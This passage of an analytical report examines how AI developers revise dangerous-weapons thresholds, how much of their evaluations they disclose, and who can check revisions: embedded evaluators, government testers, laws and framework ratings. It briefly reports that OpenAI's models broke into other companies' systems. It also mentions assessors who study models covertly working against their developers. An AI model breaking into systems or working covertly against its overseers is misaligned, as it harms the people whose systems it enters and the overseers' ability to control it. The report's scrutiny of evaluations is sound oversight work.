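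They counted 23 criteria rather than 28, apparently because some are alternatives to each other. Sixteen were met at least partly by at least one report for some test, and eight of those were met fully. No report met the other seven.

| Report | Criteria met at least partly, for a single test |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 for one test, 8 of 22 for another |
| Claude Opus 4 | At most 11 of 23 |
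| Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 |

None of the three printed a sample question, described elicitation in full, or specified which results would have led to a different conclusion. Secrecy could explain the first two omissions, but it is a weak reason for the third.

Some of the missing details could change a reader's view of a model. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three of six tests and plausibly level with them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

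OpenAI's report had a different problem. OpenAI asked o3 and its predecessor o1 to pick one correct answer per question on an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test. Both scored 59%, so o3 seemed no better. SecureBio later tested them in a harder format, where a model has to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. SecureBio recommended that format only after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI could not have known to use it. Still, a harmless detail such as the answer format can change how two models compare.

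Nobody seems to have published STREAM scores for later models. The nearest substitute is the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, which in July 2025 rated Anthropic's level of detail as high and Google DeepMind's as moderate, and found no such tests from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anthropic's rating was for Opus 4, whose report met fewer than half of the STREAM criteria on any single test, so "high" meant high relative to the industry. The institute's November update covered newer models and recorded that Anthropic had run no chemical risk evaluations on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it did not use STREAM either.

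Anthropic's 2026 cards would probably do better on some points. For the main sequence-modelling task, the company gives the number of attempts, the limits on time and computing, and how many people set the human baseline and where they came from. But it publishes no sample item and does not say which combination of results would have put Mythos 5 over the threshold.

### Hazardous and harmless details

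STREAM and the system cards suggest a fairly clear division.

| Part of the test | Often hazardous to publish | Rarely hazardous to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Full questions, answers and weapons plans | Purpose, number of questions, answer format, a redacted sample |
| People | Anything that identifies them | Number of participants and graders, their training, who employed them |
| Baseline | The control group's actual plans | What the control group could use, its size and its scores |
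| Pass mark | Parts of the threat analysis behind it | The number, the date it was set, whether it has changed |
| Elicitation | Methods for getting past refusals | Model version, time, number of attempts, computing budget |
| Result | The particular errors in a dangerous plan | Scores, their uncertainty, disagreements among graders |
| Changes since the last report | Weaknesses that the developer has not yet fixed | Tests added or dropped, new grading rules, old models' scores under them |

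Nearly everything in the right-hand column would help an outsider tell a refinement from a moved goalpost. The date of a pass mark shows whether the developer chose it before seeing the scores. Old models' scores under new grading rules show how the change in rules affects results.

A very high score on a test of one dangerous skill could attract attackers to a model, and the members of a small panel in a narrow field may be easy to identify. A developer can usually handle these borderline cases by giving a range or combining scores for several skills into one figure.

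Such details also take little space. McCaslin and colleagues found that a few sentences are enough for many of their criteria, and they offer a three-page template. Anthropic used a footnote in its February Risk Report to explain one large change, replacing "CBRN" with "CB". Its reason was that knowledge speeds up the development of chemical and biological weapons more, whereas radiological and nuclear weapons depend more on access to materials. Because Anthropic stated this reason, readers can assess it, and Amazon's radiological results give them some cause to disagree.

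### Safety as a reason and as an excuse

Developers have a good case for withholding some of this. They cannot take back a hazardous detail once it is public, and facts that look harmless separately may be useful together. Elicitation methods can help attackers and are worth money to competitors. Staff often write system cards in a hurry before a launch. Reed and colleagues accept that a company may be justified in relying on an overall judgement, which is harder to set out in advance than a pass mark. They ask only for an indicative list of worrying results, which the company could later revise.

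Critics reply that companies withhold much more than the dangerous details. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* makes this point about Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google said the model did not yet "consistently or completely" help people through the key difficult steps, but published only six multiple-choice results. It was unclear whether Google thought the model was weaker than a human expert, or thought it was safe even if it was stronger. Google could have clarified this in one sentence without discussing biology.

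McCaslin and colleagues explain why outsiders should not simply trust a company that withholds details of its tests. They cite Volkswagen, which manipulated its emissions tests, and Merck, which obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years. Nothing comparable has come to light about AI developers' tests for weapons risks. But a developer that withholds data on safety grounds has an advantage Volkswagen lacked, because asking for the data can look irresponsible.

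When a developer says it withheld a figure for safety, the best way to test that explanation is often to compare its report with those of competitors. All three companies in the 2025 comparison used a version of the same virology test. Google gave confidence intervals but no human baseline, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the baseline but no confidence intervals. If a competitor has already published the same kind of figure for nearly the same test, safety can hardly be the reason for leaving it out. The developer more likely omitted it out of habit or haste, or possibly because doing so was convenient.

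### What silence can mean

A reader can infer bad news from a missing result only if the company was more likely to publish good news. Suppose (with invented figures) that a company publishes a reassuring result nine times out of ten and an awkward one half the time, and that both are equally likely beforehand. If the result is missing, the chance that it was awkward rises from 50% to 83%. But if the detail is so hazardous that the company would withhold it either way, the chance stays at 50%.

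Not publishing the items in the table's right-hand column is therefore more suspicious than not publishing those in the left, and it is most suspicious when a company used to publish them. Anthropic published the old and new CB-2 wording side by side for Opus 4.8, where the difference hardly mattered, but left out the old wording for Mythos 5 two weeks later.

However, a company may also say nothing about a problem because it doesn't know about it. The Next Web reported that the gap in Anthropic's biological filters lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, so it was open when the February Risk Report came out. The report did not mention the gap, but according to rud.is, Anthropic had not yet noticed it. Readers would have been wrong to infer from the silence either that Anthropic was hiding a problem or that the filters were working.

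Mowshowitz thought better of Anthropic after the August report because it revealed so much that it did not have to, provided "they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Readers cannot rule that out from the document alone. A developer could make its omissions easier to interpret by listing them and saying whether each item was hazardous, owned by a partner, commercially sensitive or never measured. Outside reviewers can do something similar. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, tried in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* to mark each conclusion that relied on evidence the public cannot see.

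## Who outside the company can check a revision

Public documents usually show that a developer has changed its rules. They seldom show how the change affected the verdict on a real model, and almost never show who wanted the change or why. An outsider would need private test results or internal records to find out, and in most cases the company decides who sees them.

### Redlines, change logs and admissions

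Anthropic keeps past versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) online, with dated notes on the changes. It provides a redline for version 2.2 but not for 2.1. A redline for 2.1 would have been short and would have immediately shown readers that the "minor" updates added CBRN-4.

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard originally made an exception for "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning that the company did not promise to stop them from stealing a model. On 14 May 2025, version 2.2 of the company's policy widened the exception to all sophisticated insiders. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard. Anyone who reads the redline can see that Anthropic loosened the rule, and when. But the record doesn't show whether the company had found it could not meet the old requirement in time for the launch, or had never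 meant to promise so much.

A change log is less reliable than a redline because its author chooses what to mention. In April 2025, OpenAI removed the clause about "anyone" from its Critical level but didn't list the change in its log, so readers could find it only by comparing the two texts.

Even a complete record helps only people who know there is a change to look up. Mowshowitz reviews Anthropic's major releases at length, but he learned of RSP 3.3 from a system card dated two days after the new version took effect. The August 2026 Risk Report includes the new CB-2 wording in its section on policy changes since February. That entry is less than a page long and appeared two months after Mythos 5 was released.

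The most candid entry in Anthropic's log, from October 2024, lists four ways the company had fallen short of its own policy. Two were the late evaluations and the missing elicitation techniques. Anthropic had also replaced the tasks the policy specified for testing autonomy, although on one reading it should have changed the policy first. In one domain, which it did not name, it had not designed its tests to provide the required safety margin for further growth in model scale.

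Anthropic judged that all four departures posed minimal risk. For elicitation, it began tracking the gaps in its practice. In the other three cases, it changed the policy by lengthening the testing interval, clearing up the ambiguity about the autonomy tasks, and noting that it could not yet predict safety margins with confidence. Each change is defensible, but together they show how easily a company can respond to a breach by revising its policy. Readers also have only Anthropic's word that there were no other departures.

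Employees might know of more. In March 2026 Anthropic published an updated policy on reporting noncompliance, which gives staff more channels and lets them ask informally whether something might violate the RSP. The policy helps if the company breaks a rule, but it probably wouldn't help an employee who thought CB-2 had become too weak, because Anthropic breaks no rule when it rewords a threshold through the proper procedure.

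Outsiders can also check a revision against published test results, but Epoch AI found that they could clearly interpret only the benchmark results. Benchmarks made up around 40% of Anthropic's biorisk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The evidence that decided the CB-2 verdicts came mostly from tests with people rather than benchmarks.

### Reviewers who see private material

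Version 3.2 of the RSP, from April 2026, allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an external review of a Risk Report. Anthropic's choice of reviewers needs the Trust's approval, and Anthropic must also brief the Trust regularly. The Trust had not requested a review of the August report, which covered Mythos 5 and was the first to include the reworded CB-2. Mowshowitz thought the Trust should at least do so next time. The new power covers Risk Reports but not the policy itself, so a reviewer would see a new threshold only after Anthropic had started using it.

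An outside review of an Anthropic document can be critical, as METR's review of the February 2026 Risk Report was. METR reviewed the section on automated research and development, where Anthropic had concluded that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's weaker models was very low. METR saw non-public material and found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

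Much of METR's criticism concerned an internal survey about how staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative, which readers of a published summary would have had little chance of catching. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. Critics could make much the same objection to the new CB-2 wording, which leaves out models that only make an expert team faster.

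METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. With only the evidence in the original report, it would probably have disagreed. It would be just as useful for reviewers of a revised threshold to separate whether the verdict is correct from whether it is well supported. METR published both its original review and an updated one that took account of Anthropic's planned corrections, with an appendix on the differences. The updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* retained the main criticism.

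Reviewers with private access can also check whether a company has good reasons for its redactions. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw drafts with and without the redactions and found them justified on balance. It did similar work for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Opus 4.6. However, METR said in the 2025 review that it had to assume Anthropic was answering many questions in good faith, and that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review.

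These reviews cover what AI systems might do on their own or how they might affect AI research, while weapons risks get less outside attention. Before releasing Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic let third parties examine a near-final version for autonomy and several other risks, but it disclosed no third-party assessment of chemical or biological risks. The outside reviewers who studied the public evidence that month found this "highly concerning", although they agreed with the CB-2 verdict.

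They wanted an assessor to see all the non-public data behind the verdict, ask follow-up questions and publish a conclusion. They cited SecureBio's report on a recent Anthropic Risk Report as a model and wanted similar assessments for every major release. A reviewer with that access could also use the same ratings, transcripts and trial results to judge Mythos 5 under both version 3.1 and version 3.3, and could publish the two verdicts without revealing anything hazardous.

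### Assessors inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, who work inside it with access similar to an employee's. The first partner was the consulting company Accenture. Its specialist AI business, Faculty, is to test models and their safeguards and assess alignment, meaning whether models behave as their developers intend. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards yet for what such evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay for them. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years.

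METR followed in October. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), six METR staff get access much like that of the company's own risk assessors, and METR publishes its findings. Anthropic cannot veto a report, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. Anthropic also named SecureBio as an evaluator, but evaluators other than METR have less access and more limited rights to publish.

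On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with four assessors. The table shows what the seven arrangements at the two companies cover.

| Company | Assessor | Main subject | Chemical and biological risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Not singled out |
| Anthropic | Accenture | Red teaming, alignment and safeguards | Not singled out |
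| Anthropic | SecureBio | Evaluation of models | Its specialism |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | No |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training by studying models' internals | No |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour during a large training run, and the systems that monitor for it | No |
| OpenAI | Transluce | The quality of internal alignment tests | No |

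Only SecureBio specialises in biological risk. It is the organisation best qualified to check a revised weapons threshold, but it has weaker rights than METR, which mostly studies other dangers. OpenAI's first assessments focus on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use. That focus is understandable because OpenAI's models broke into other companies' systems over the summer, but it leaves the company's biological and chemical thresholds without an embedded assessor.

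The OpenAI projects are also short. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that their access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

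OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, a condition that would matter a great deal to anyone investigating a revision. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. If an employee told an assessor working under similar terms that the drafters of a new threshold had already seen the next model's test results, the assessor would need to find the dated drafts or get the company's confirmation before publishing the claim.

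Amodei asked embedded evaluators mainly to verify that a company follows its safety practices and commitments. An evaluator who checked Mythos 5 in June 2026 against the policy then in force would have applied version 3.3. To judge the rewording, the evaluator would also need permission to compare versions and to ask whether the new one is sound.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes the more basic objection that METR is too small, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. Gyges quotes METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

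The objection about authority seems the most serious. Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, but a bank, unlike Anthropic, cannot dismiss its examiners. The personal ties are also a fair reason for caution, though METR has published a review that found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Its independence would face a tougher test if it thought a profitable model was too dangerous to release.

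Embedded evaluators can still find problems that nobody outside could. The public learned of the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological filters only because Anthropic disclosed it, as The Next Web reported. An evaluator with access to internal systems might have noticed it sooner.

### Government testers

Governments can test models without adopting the developer's pass marks. In late 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes (now the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) published results from joint pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. Both sets of tests covered biological capabilities and compared the new model with older ones, but the institutes did not judge whether either model was safe to release.

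An institute that ran the same biological tests on every major model and kept the questions secret could tell whether a company had raised a threshold just as its models were approaching the old one. But the institutes test models rather than policies, and the developers gave them access voluntarily. Some of the most relevant government results are also kept from the public. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which tests Anthropic's models, may know whether dropping nuclear and radiological weapons from the threat models was wise.

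### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and review it at least once a year. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, which can include failing to follow its own framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) notes that it is still unclear what exactly counts as a violation.

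The company has to justify the change, but no authority approves it beforehand, and a paragraph about tracking the threat more accurately could be enough to comply. Even so, a duty to give reasons would have been useful for CB-2, which Anthropic's change log covered in a single clause.

That duty may not apply to the companies' voluntary policies, which are the documents that matter most. Anthropic published a separate legal document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025, and OpenAI has its Frontier Governance Framework. A company that rewords a threshold only in its voluntary policy may not have to justify the change. Outsiders therefore have to compare each company's two sets of documents and check whether a threshold that moved in one also moved in the other.

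New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so it adds nothing yet. As amended, it closely follows California's approach to frameworks.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Signatories must keep a change log, with version numbers and dates, that explains how and why they updated their framework. They must give the EU's AI Office the unredacted text of the updated framework within five business days of confirming an update. They must also regularly assess whether the framework is still adequate and whether they are following it.

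The developer makes that assessment itself, but the AI Office does not have to accept it. Since August 2026 the EU has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models, including by demanding information, evaluating a model and requiring a company to reduce a serious risk. The AI Office could therefore object to the substance of a new threshold, which neither the Californian nor the New York law provides for. But the public does not see the unredacted frameworks, so outsiders may never learn whether the AI Office questioned a change.

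### What framework ratings can detect

Outsiders can rate safety frameworks without private access. In a study at the nonprofit SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues rated twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary treatment). Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and OpenAI came second with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

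These scores apply to the frameworks of 2025. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of the RSP, so it doesn't reflect the February 2026 rewrite or the later changes to CB-2. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third with 24%.

Several of the low scores concern outside checks. Anthropic promised third-party reviews about once a year of whether it had followed its procedures, but not of whether the results were any good. None of the twelve frameworks included a promise to let outside evaluators publish without interference. Anthropic's terms for METR improve on that, but they come from an agreement with that one evaluator and aren't a general rule.

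The method can detect some kinds of weakening. Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks during the study, and Stelling and colleagues scored both versions of each. In February 2025, xAI committed to outside red teaming of its safeguards. In August, it wrote only that it "may" give outside red teams unredacted versions of its publications, and its scores for outside verification fell.

Google DeepMind's revision replaced the references to "dual-use scientific protocols" and a "self-replicating CBRN agent" in its CBRN threshold with "uplift in reference scenarios". Stelling and colleagues lowered the score because the definition had become less precise. That is a fair criticism of the drafting, but a vaguer threshold is not necessarily harder for a model to reach. The new threshold could even cover more models, depending on which scenarios Google DeepMind uses.

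The opposite error is more worrying. Stelling and colleagues rate whether a framework contains a commitment, not the commitment's quality, and they acknowledge that a company could score well with a threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model. The new CB-2 wording describes the team, its budget, the kind of help and the baseline more exactly than the old wording. A rating based on precision might therefore have gone up even though the threshold became harder to reach.

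Changes to a single rule are also hard to see in a total score. If all 65 criteria counted equally, a drop from 75% to 25% on one of them would lower the total by less than one percentage point. To find a weakened threshold, readers need the score for each criterion and the quotations behind it, which Stelling and colleagues publish in an appendix.

Outsiders could trace one of xAI's revisions from public documents and test results. An early draft of the company's framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. xAI removed the thresholds from the final framework, which came out in August. Outsiders still don't know why.

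## How to tell a better standard from a shifted one

Philosophers of science have long worked on a similar problem. When an observation contradicts a theory, a scientist can usually save the theory by adding an assumption or redefining a word. Some of these repairs have led to discoveries, while others have only protected a mistake, and it is often hard to tell which is which when someone first proposes them.

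### Rescuing a theory

Karl Popper took up the problem in Vienna in 1919. In *Science*, a lecture on his early work, Popper (1957) recalled describing a child to the psychologist Alfred Adler, who immediately explained the case with his theory of inferiority feelings, though he had never seen the child. Popper came to think that Adler's theory could explain any behaviour, whether a man drowned a child or died trying to save one. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, predicted that stars near the sun would seem slightly out of place during an eclipse, and it would have failed if astronomers had found no such shift.

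Popper concluded that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would refute it. He admitted that supporters can always save a refuted theory by inventing an assumption for the purpose, known as an ad hoc rescue, but said that doing so means "destroying, or at least lowering, its scientific status". Vagueness can protect a theory from being refuted in the first place, and Popper accused astrologers of making prophecies so loose that they could hardly fail. A threshold that requires "significant" help is vague in the same way, because a developer can interpret almost any test result as falling short of it.

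In *Falsifiability*, a chapter of his 1934 book *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper set rules for how scientists may revise a theory. They may add an assumption only if it makes the theory easier to test, so that the theory rules out more than before. Changing a definition is allowed if it is useful, but they must do it openly and then re-examine the whole theory as if it were new. If they reject an experiment that others can repeat, they need a counter-experiment.

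These rules apply fairly well to safety standards. A revised threshold should make it clearer which results would mean that a model had crossed it. Anthropic's new wording of CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, does this only in part. It specifies the team, the budget and the baseline, but the company has not said what test result would put a model over the threshold.

### Judging a series of changes

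Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who built on Popper's work, thought that a single failed prediction proved very little. His *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968) discusses the old hypothesis that the atomic weight of every element is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine, at 35.5, seemed to refute it. But that conclusion relied on a second theory, that the chemists' procedures had produced pure chlorine, which turned out to be false because ordinary chlorine is a mixture of two isotopes. When a test result conflicts with what a developer believes about its model, the fault may likewise lie in the test.

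Lakatos therefore judged a series of theories instead of one theory at a time. A series is progressive if each version rules out more than the last and some of its new predictions come true. It is degenerating if the changes only account for facts already known. In the radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) gave the example of Edmond Halley, who used Newton's theory to correctly predict when a comet would return. Marxists, he argued, had explained their failed predictions only after the event.

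A safety standard could be progressive in this sense. CB-2 is now based on the assumption that scarce expertise is the main barrier to novel weapons. If that is right, an AI model should help teams that lack a specialist much more than teams that already have one. Anthropic could test this by comparing both kinds of team on harmless projects, with and without the model. If the teams with specialists also did far better with AI, the company would have reason to doubt the assumption. A standard would be closer to degenerating if its developer answered each worrying result with a new reason why the model had not crossed the threshold.

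Lakatos offered no "instant rationality" for judging research programmes, since a new one may need decades to succeed. He also thought it honest to stay with a degenerating programme as long as its supporters kept the record public. According to PhilPapers' *Imre Lakatos*, the philosopher Paul Feyerabend called this "anarchism in disguise" because Lakatos never told scientists when they must give up. That may be tolerable for a physicist, but it is a serious gap for a company with a launch next month.

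### Choosing the criteria after seeing the results

Preregistration addresses the narrower problem of telling a prediction from an explanation thought of later. Researchers publish their hypothesis and planned analysis before they see the data. Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2017), in *The Preregistration Revolution*, imagine a researcher who predicts that a treatment will improve health, measures five outcomes, and then decides that the one showing a benefit was the most relevant all along. If the treatment does nothing and each outcome independently has a 5% chance of looking positive by luck, the chance that at least one does is about 23%.

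The researcher need not be dishonest. Because of hindsight bias, people who know a result tend to believe they would have predicted it. The same could easily happen to assessors who see a worrying score and then think of a good reason why the test never measured the real danger.

The trial at Amazon shows how much the choice of criteria can matter. Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement only if it appeared in both new and revised plans. For chemical weapons, the model somewhat improved the practical side of revised plans but not their technical quality, and the plans met one of two thresholds for likely success. Using criteria they had set beforehand, the researchers concluded that there was "no material uplift". If they had chosen the criteria afterwards, they could have made a reasonable case for either answer.

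Plans also go wrong for innocent reasons. Nosek and colleagues describe a researcher who plans to study 100 infants but can recruit only 60, some of whom fall asleep. If she records the changes to her plan before looking at the outcomes, they do little harm. Recording them afterward carries a greater risk of bias, but readers can still judge what she changed and why. *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (2024) argues that departing from a plan can make a test more severe as well as less severe.

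The evidence that preregistration works is mixed. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar ones that were not preregistered. The researchers had expected fewer positive results among the preregistered studies, which would suggest less cherry-picking, but did not find this. A plan published in advance can also be flawed. In May 2025, Anthropic published a threshold for its planning trial that, read literally, no model could have reached.

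### Where the comparison with science fails

Unlike a theory, which only tries to describe the world, a threshold is also a rule about what to do. No experiment can establish how much extra risk is acceptable, so a company may have a good reason to change its threshold even when it has learned nothing new about its models. For example, it may find that its filters hold back more medical research than it had expected.

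The two possible mistakes also differ greatly in severity. Wrongly treating a harmless model as dangerous annoys customers and slows down some biologists, while wrongly treating a dangerous model as harmless could kill people. *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, a 1953 paper by the philosopher Richard Rudner, uses examples from factory quality control to argue that how sure people need to be before accepting a hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be. *Inductive Risk* quotes a later version of this argument from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who wants scientists to consider the consequences of error and "set burdens of proof accordingly".

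A simple rule puts this into numbers. Let F be the cost of protecting a harmless model and M the cost of leaving a dangerous one unprotected. Safeguards are worth having if the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds:

F ÷ (F + M)

If M is 19 times F, the answer is 1 in 20, or 5%. A developer that thinks its model is "probably" below the line, say with 70% confidence, should still apply the safeguards, because the remaining 30% chance is well above 5%. If better filters cut F by half, the figure falls to about 2.6%, which is a reason to apply safeguards sooner.

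A developer needs stronger evidence to loosen a standard than to tighten it, because a standard that is too lax can do more harm than one that is too strict. A scientist can treat two rival theories alike while waiting for more data, but a developer might learn that its standard is too lax only from an attack.

### Six questions to ask about a revision

One test, based on Popper's rule against ad hoc rescues, is whether the developer published new evidence for the change. If it did not, the old standard may still be right and merely have become inconvenient. But new evidence can be one-sided, because people look harder for errors in results they dislike. For example, Anthropic blamed a faulty grading script for one of Mythos Preview's low scores only after that score had become awkward. Some good revisions also need no new evidence, such as correcting a policy in which two parts contradict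 each other.

The lesson of preregistration is to ask whether the developer made the change before it knew the results. A company cannot have fitted a threshold to scores that did not exist yet. The relevant date is when the company drafted the wording, not when it published it. Nosek and colleagues suggest that researchers can scramble part of a dataset and settle their methods before they see the real outcomes. A developer could similarly keep the next model's scores from the people who draft its thresholds.

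Timing is still an imperfect guide. A company can usually guess that its next model will score higher, so even an early change can be self-serving. A late change can also be right, because some flaws show up only when a strong model is tested. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that researchers can draw valid statistical conclusions without preregistration. Likewise, an argument for a new threshold can be sound even if someone thinks of it after the results come in, though outsiders then have more reason to check it.

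An honest developer should sometimes discover that its standard was too lax and revise it against its own interest, so a long run of changes that all make release easier is suspicious. However, some changes look strict but have little effect. When Anthropic reworded CB-2, it lowered the scale of harm that a weapon must be able to cause, but that condition had probably never kept a model below the threshold. A company's interest can also be hard to identify, because caution may win it customers or impress regulators.

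Popper's demand to examine a redefined theory as if it were new means, in this case, re-scoring earlier models under the revised standard. This is the most direct way to see what a revision does, but only if the developer picks models that fall between the old threshold and the new one, because all others get the same verdict under both. Anthropic's comparison of the two CB-2 wordings for the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 was therefore of little use. Re-scoring also takes judgement, and assessors who apply the old wording may interpret it in light of the new one.

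Readers should also check whether the safeguards changed, because a new label matters less if the filters and security stay the same. But policies also promise future safeguards, and checking only the current ones would miss a change to those promises. GovAI found that Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite left every existing protection in place and weakened only the commitment to stronger ones later.

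Finally, did the developer openly acknowledge the change? Popper's ban on quiet changes of usage and Lakatos's demand for a public record both support this test. Scientists often fail it. Willroth and Atherton (2024) cite a check of 27 preregistered psychology studies, which found that 25 had departed from their plans and that more than a third of those reported none of the departures. The researchers who ran those studies gave excuses such as typing errors, requests from reviewers, and details they had thought too minor to mention.

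Willroth and Atherton also asked 34 journal editors how a departure would affect their view of a paper, on a scale from 1 (very negatively) to 5 (very positively). Departures averaged 3.3 when the authors disclosed them and 1.3 when reviewers discovered them. The sample included only a fifth of the editors contacted, so it may lean towards people who care about the subject. The gap is still large, and it gives developers a selfish reason to disclose changes. But a company can also openly announce a bad change, and readers may then give it too much credit for candour.

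### Five revisions compared

The table applies the six questions to four revisions and one decision, Anthropic's choice to give Claude Opus 4 stronger protections as a precaution. That decision did not change the threshold, so it is mainly useful for comparison. "Not on record" means that the answer is not in the public documents.

| Question | Radiological and nuclear risk dropped | OpenAI's lower levels removed | CB-2 reworded | Pass marks given a smaller role | Opus 4 protected as a precaution |
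|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence? | No, only reasons | No, only a reason | None published | Yes, old tests no longer separated models | Yes, a trial result close to the mark |
| Before results? | Not on record | Not on record | Not on record | After older models' results; for Mythos Preview, not on record | Mark set before the trial |
| Against the developer's interest? | No | No | Hardly | Partly | Yes |
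| Earlier models re-scored? | No | No | By argument only; no old-wording verdict on Mythos 5 | Scores published, but no verdicts under the old rule | One, under new grading rules |
| Safeguards changed? | No known loosening | No | Filters added for the next model, later narrowed | No | Strengthened, just after one security rule was loosened |
| Openly called a change? | OpenAI yes; Anthropic in a footnote elsewhere | Yes | Called both a revision and a clarification | Yes | Yes |

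Adding up the answers as points would be a mistake. OpenAI's removal of its Low and Medium levels does badly on most of the questions, but it probably did little harm because the company did not base its main safety decisions on those levels. The rewording of CB-2 does about as badly, but its missing answers matter a great deal because a model came close to the threshold two weeks later. The new filters count in Anthropic's favour, but they do not show whether the new wording describes the danger better than the old.

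Giving pass marks a smaller role looks most like a refinement. Anthropic's published scores show that the old marks had stopped separating dangerous models from harmless ones, and the company kept safeguards on models that fell short of a mark. The weakness is that Anthropic did not replace the old marks with an equally clear trigger.

GovAI noted that Anthropic's new policy did not explain its treatment of radiological and nuclear weapons, and guessed that the company now thought these risks were unlikely to lead to catastrophe. Anthropic did give a reason in a footnote to its Risk Report, but readers of the policy could easily miss it. Amazon's later radiological result gives outsiders some cause to question that reason.

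Most of the gaps are about timing, and a developer could fill them by publishing a few dates. The blog post *Multi-Stage Registration*, by Cas Goos, proposes that researchers update their registered plans publicly, in stages. Goos warns that otherwise each departure from a plan makes its guarantee less convincing. A developer could similarly register each new threshold, with a date and a reason, before it starts testing the next model.

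### How much a run of favourable changes proves

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, can show how much a pattern of revisions should shift a reader's opinion. In an example with invented figures, a reader thinks a company is equally likely to revise its standards sincerely or to suit itself. Sincere revisions favour the company half the time, and self-serving ones 90% of the time.

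If three revisions in a row favour the company, the probability that it is self-serving becomes:

0.9³ ÷ (0.9³ + 0.5³) = 0.729 ÷ 0.854 ≈ 85%

If two favour it and one goes against it, the result is:

(0.9² × 0.1) ÷ (0.9² × 0.1 + 0.5³) = 0.081 ÷ 0.206 ≈ 39%

An unfavourable revision is therefore stronger evidence about a company's sincerity than a favourable one. A sincere company is five times as likely as a self-serving one to make an unfavourable revision, whereas a self-serving company is only 1.8 times as likely as a sincere one to make a favourable revision. It takes almost three favourable revisions to cancel out one unfavourable one.

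The calculation assumes that the revisions are independent, but real revisions often are not. A company may rewrite its whole policy at once, or one discovery may affect several thresholds. If all three favourable changes follow from a single decision, they amount to one piece of evidence, and the probability is only 64%. If they are equally likely to share a cause or to be independent, it is about 72%.

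Counting each change in the table separately would exaggerate the evidence, because each company made several changes at once. In a single document in April 2025, OpenAI removed its lower levels and stopped tracking radiological and nuclear weapons. In its February 2026 overhaul, Anthropic dropped those weapons from its policy and gave its pass marks a smaller role. Combining the two companies' changes would also exaggerate the evidence, because the companies may have different motives.

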